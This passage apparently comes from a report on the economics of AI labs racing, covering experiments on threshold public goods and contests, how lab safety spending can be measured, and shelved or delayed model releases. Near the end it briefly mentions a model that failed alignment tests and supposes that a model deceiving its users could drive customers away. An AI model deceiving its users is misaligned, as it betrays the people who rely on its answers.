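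Some precautions in AI development may resemble the version with early benefits, for example if a few weeks of testing find most of a model's faults. A containment system that protects nobody until it is complete is closer to the version with late benefits. However, the leading labs know who their rivals are and deal with them repeatedly, and in this respect resemble the fixed pairs, where the extra choices made no significant difference.

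A wider choice can also help by making a fair share possible. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) gave each member of a ten-person group 10 tokens and paid everyone a reward if the group contributed enough. When the target was 50 tokens, groups whose members could give any amount contributed about 11 tokens more in the final rounds than groups whose members had to give all or nothing. Cadsby and Maynes explain that with a free choice, everyone can give 5 tokens, which is an equilibrium. With all or nothing, five people have to give everything while the other five give nothing, and the group has no obvious way to decide who gives.

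The same reasoning favours agreements that set an equal, moderate limit for every lab over agreements in which some labs stop and others carry on. But a lab that does less on safety than its rivals may win the race, whereas in Cadsby and Maynes' game a group that reached its target had solved its problem, and members who gave less than the others won no further prize.

The experiment also tested a promise to return everyone's tokens if the group missed its 50-token target. This promise raised contributions by about 24 tokens, twice the effect of letting people choose how much to contribute. A windfall clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed gives labs similar protection, because no lab gives something up alone.

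### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments combines a free choice of safety with a race in which carelessness also spoils what the winner gets.

A direct test could use the worked example. Half of the pairs would choose between safety levels of 0.8 and 1, and the other half could choose any level. The theory predicts 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If the experimenter then raised the loss from a disaster from 0 to 0.25, the first group should stay at 0.8 and the second should rise to about 0.63. If people with a free choice stayed near 0.8 or 1, the continuous models would be overestimating how far small cuts lower safety. People might also go lower than the theory predicts, as they did with the slider.

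Experiments on ordinary contests give another reason to expect too little safety. The economist Roman Sheremeta, who has reviewed many of them, reports that people usually put in more effort than the equilibrium predicts. If lab managers are as eager to win, labs may give up more safety than the models predict. But a player who overspends in a contest loses only money, while a lab that cuts too much safety makes its own victory dangerous. That danger might restrain people when a smaller profit would not.

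### What real labs spend

Frontier labs face the kind of commercial pressure that the race models assume. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills argues that to profit from such spending, frontier labs have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper models. It is much harder to determine how much this pressure reduces safety.

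There are no reliable and comparable figures for the share of staff, computing power or money that the leading labs devoted to safety in 2025 and 2026. The 5 per cent of computing power in Gan's model is an assumption. Even if every lab published a figure, the figures would be comparable only if the labs agreed on what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one lab could call this safety work and another product development.

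Spending is also a poor measure of safety. When each precaution slows development less, the labs in the worked example become safer without giving up any more speed, so an outsider who looked only at the lost speed would see no change. When AI becomes more capable and harder to make safe, a lab may spend more on safety each year and still become less careful, as the models define it.

To measure how much competition reduces safety, we would need to compare frontier labs with a similar lab that had no rivals, but they all have competitors. Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't solve this, because the danger, the technology and the number of competitors have all changed at the same time.

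### Delays and cancelled releases

Labs sometimes hold back models over safety concerns. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

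A lab either releases a particular model or doesn't, but most of the surrounding choices are matters of degree. OpenAI had to decide how strict its standard should be, and it kept developing other models after one failed. Anthropic's 14-day wait could have been 7 days or 30. The continuous models therefore describe labs' options more accurately.

That doesn't show that their predictions are right. A supporter of the binary models could reply that a delay of a few weeks hardly matters if every lab is still racing, and that what matters is whether they stop. Labs can also make graded choices at very different levels of safety, and we can't tell from OpenAI's standard or Anthropic's wait whether the labs are at the equivalent of 0.5 or 0.95.

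We also can't tell from the public record whether these delays are partial cooperation. OpenAI may have shelved the model purely in its own interest, because a model that deceives its users could drive customers away or expose the company to lawsuits. The delay would then be part of a one-shot equilibrium. It would be cooperation only if OpenAI held back because it expected other labs to do the same.

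Rivals' responses would be more informative. If one lab doubled its waiting period, a binary model would predict that its competitors either match it fully or do nothing, whereas in the worked example a rival goes only part of the way. Waiting periods are easier to compare than budgets, so researchers could look for such partial responses. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved its model within weeks of Amodei's call for pacing, the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord a day after the news broke, and Anthropic adopted its waiting period in November. These events are a poor test, however, because each company may have been responding to its rivals, to the government, or to the same worrying test results.
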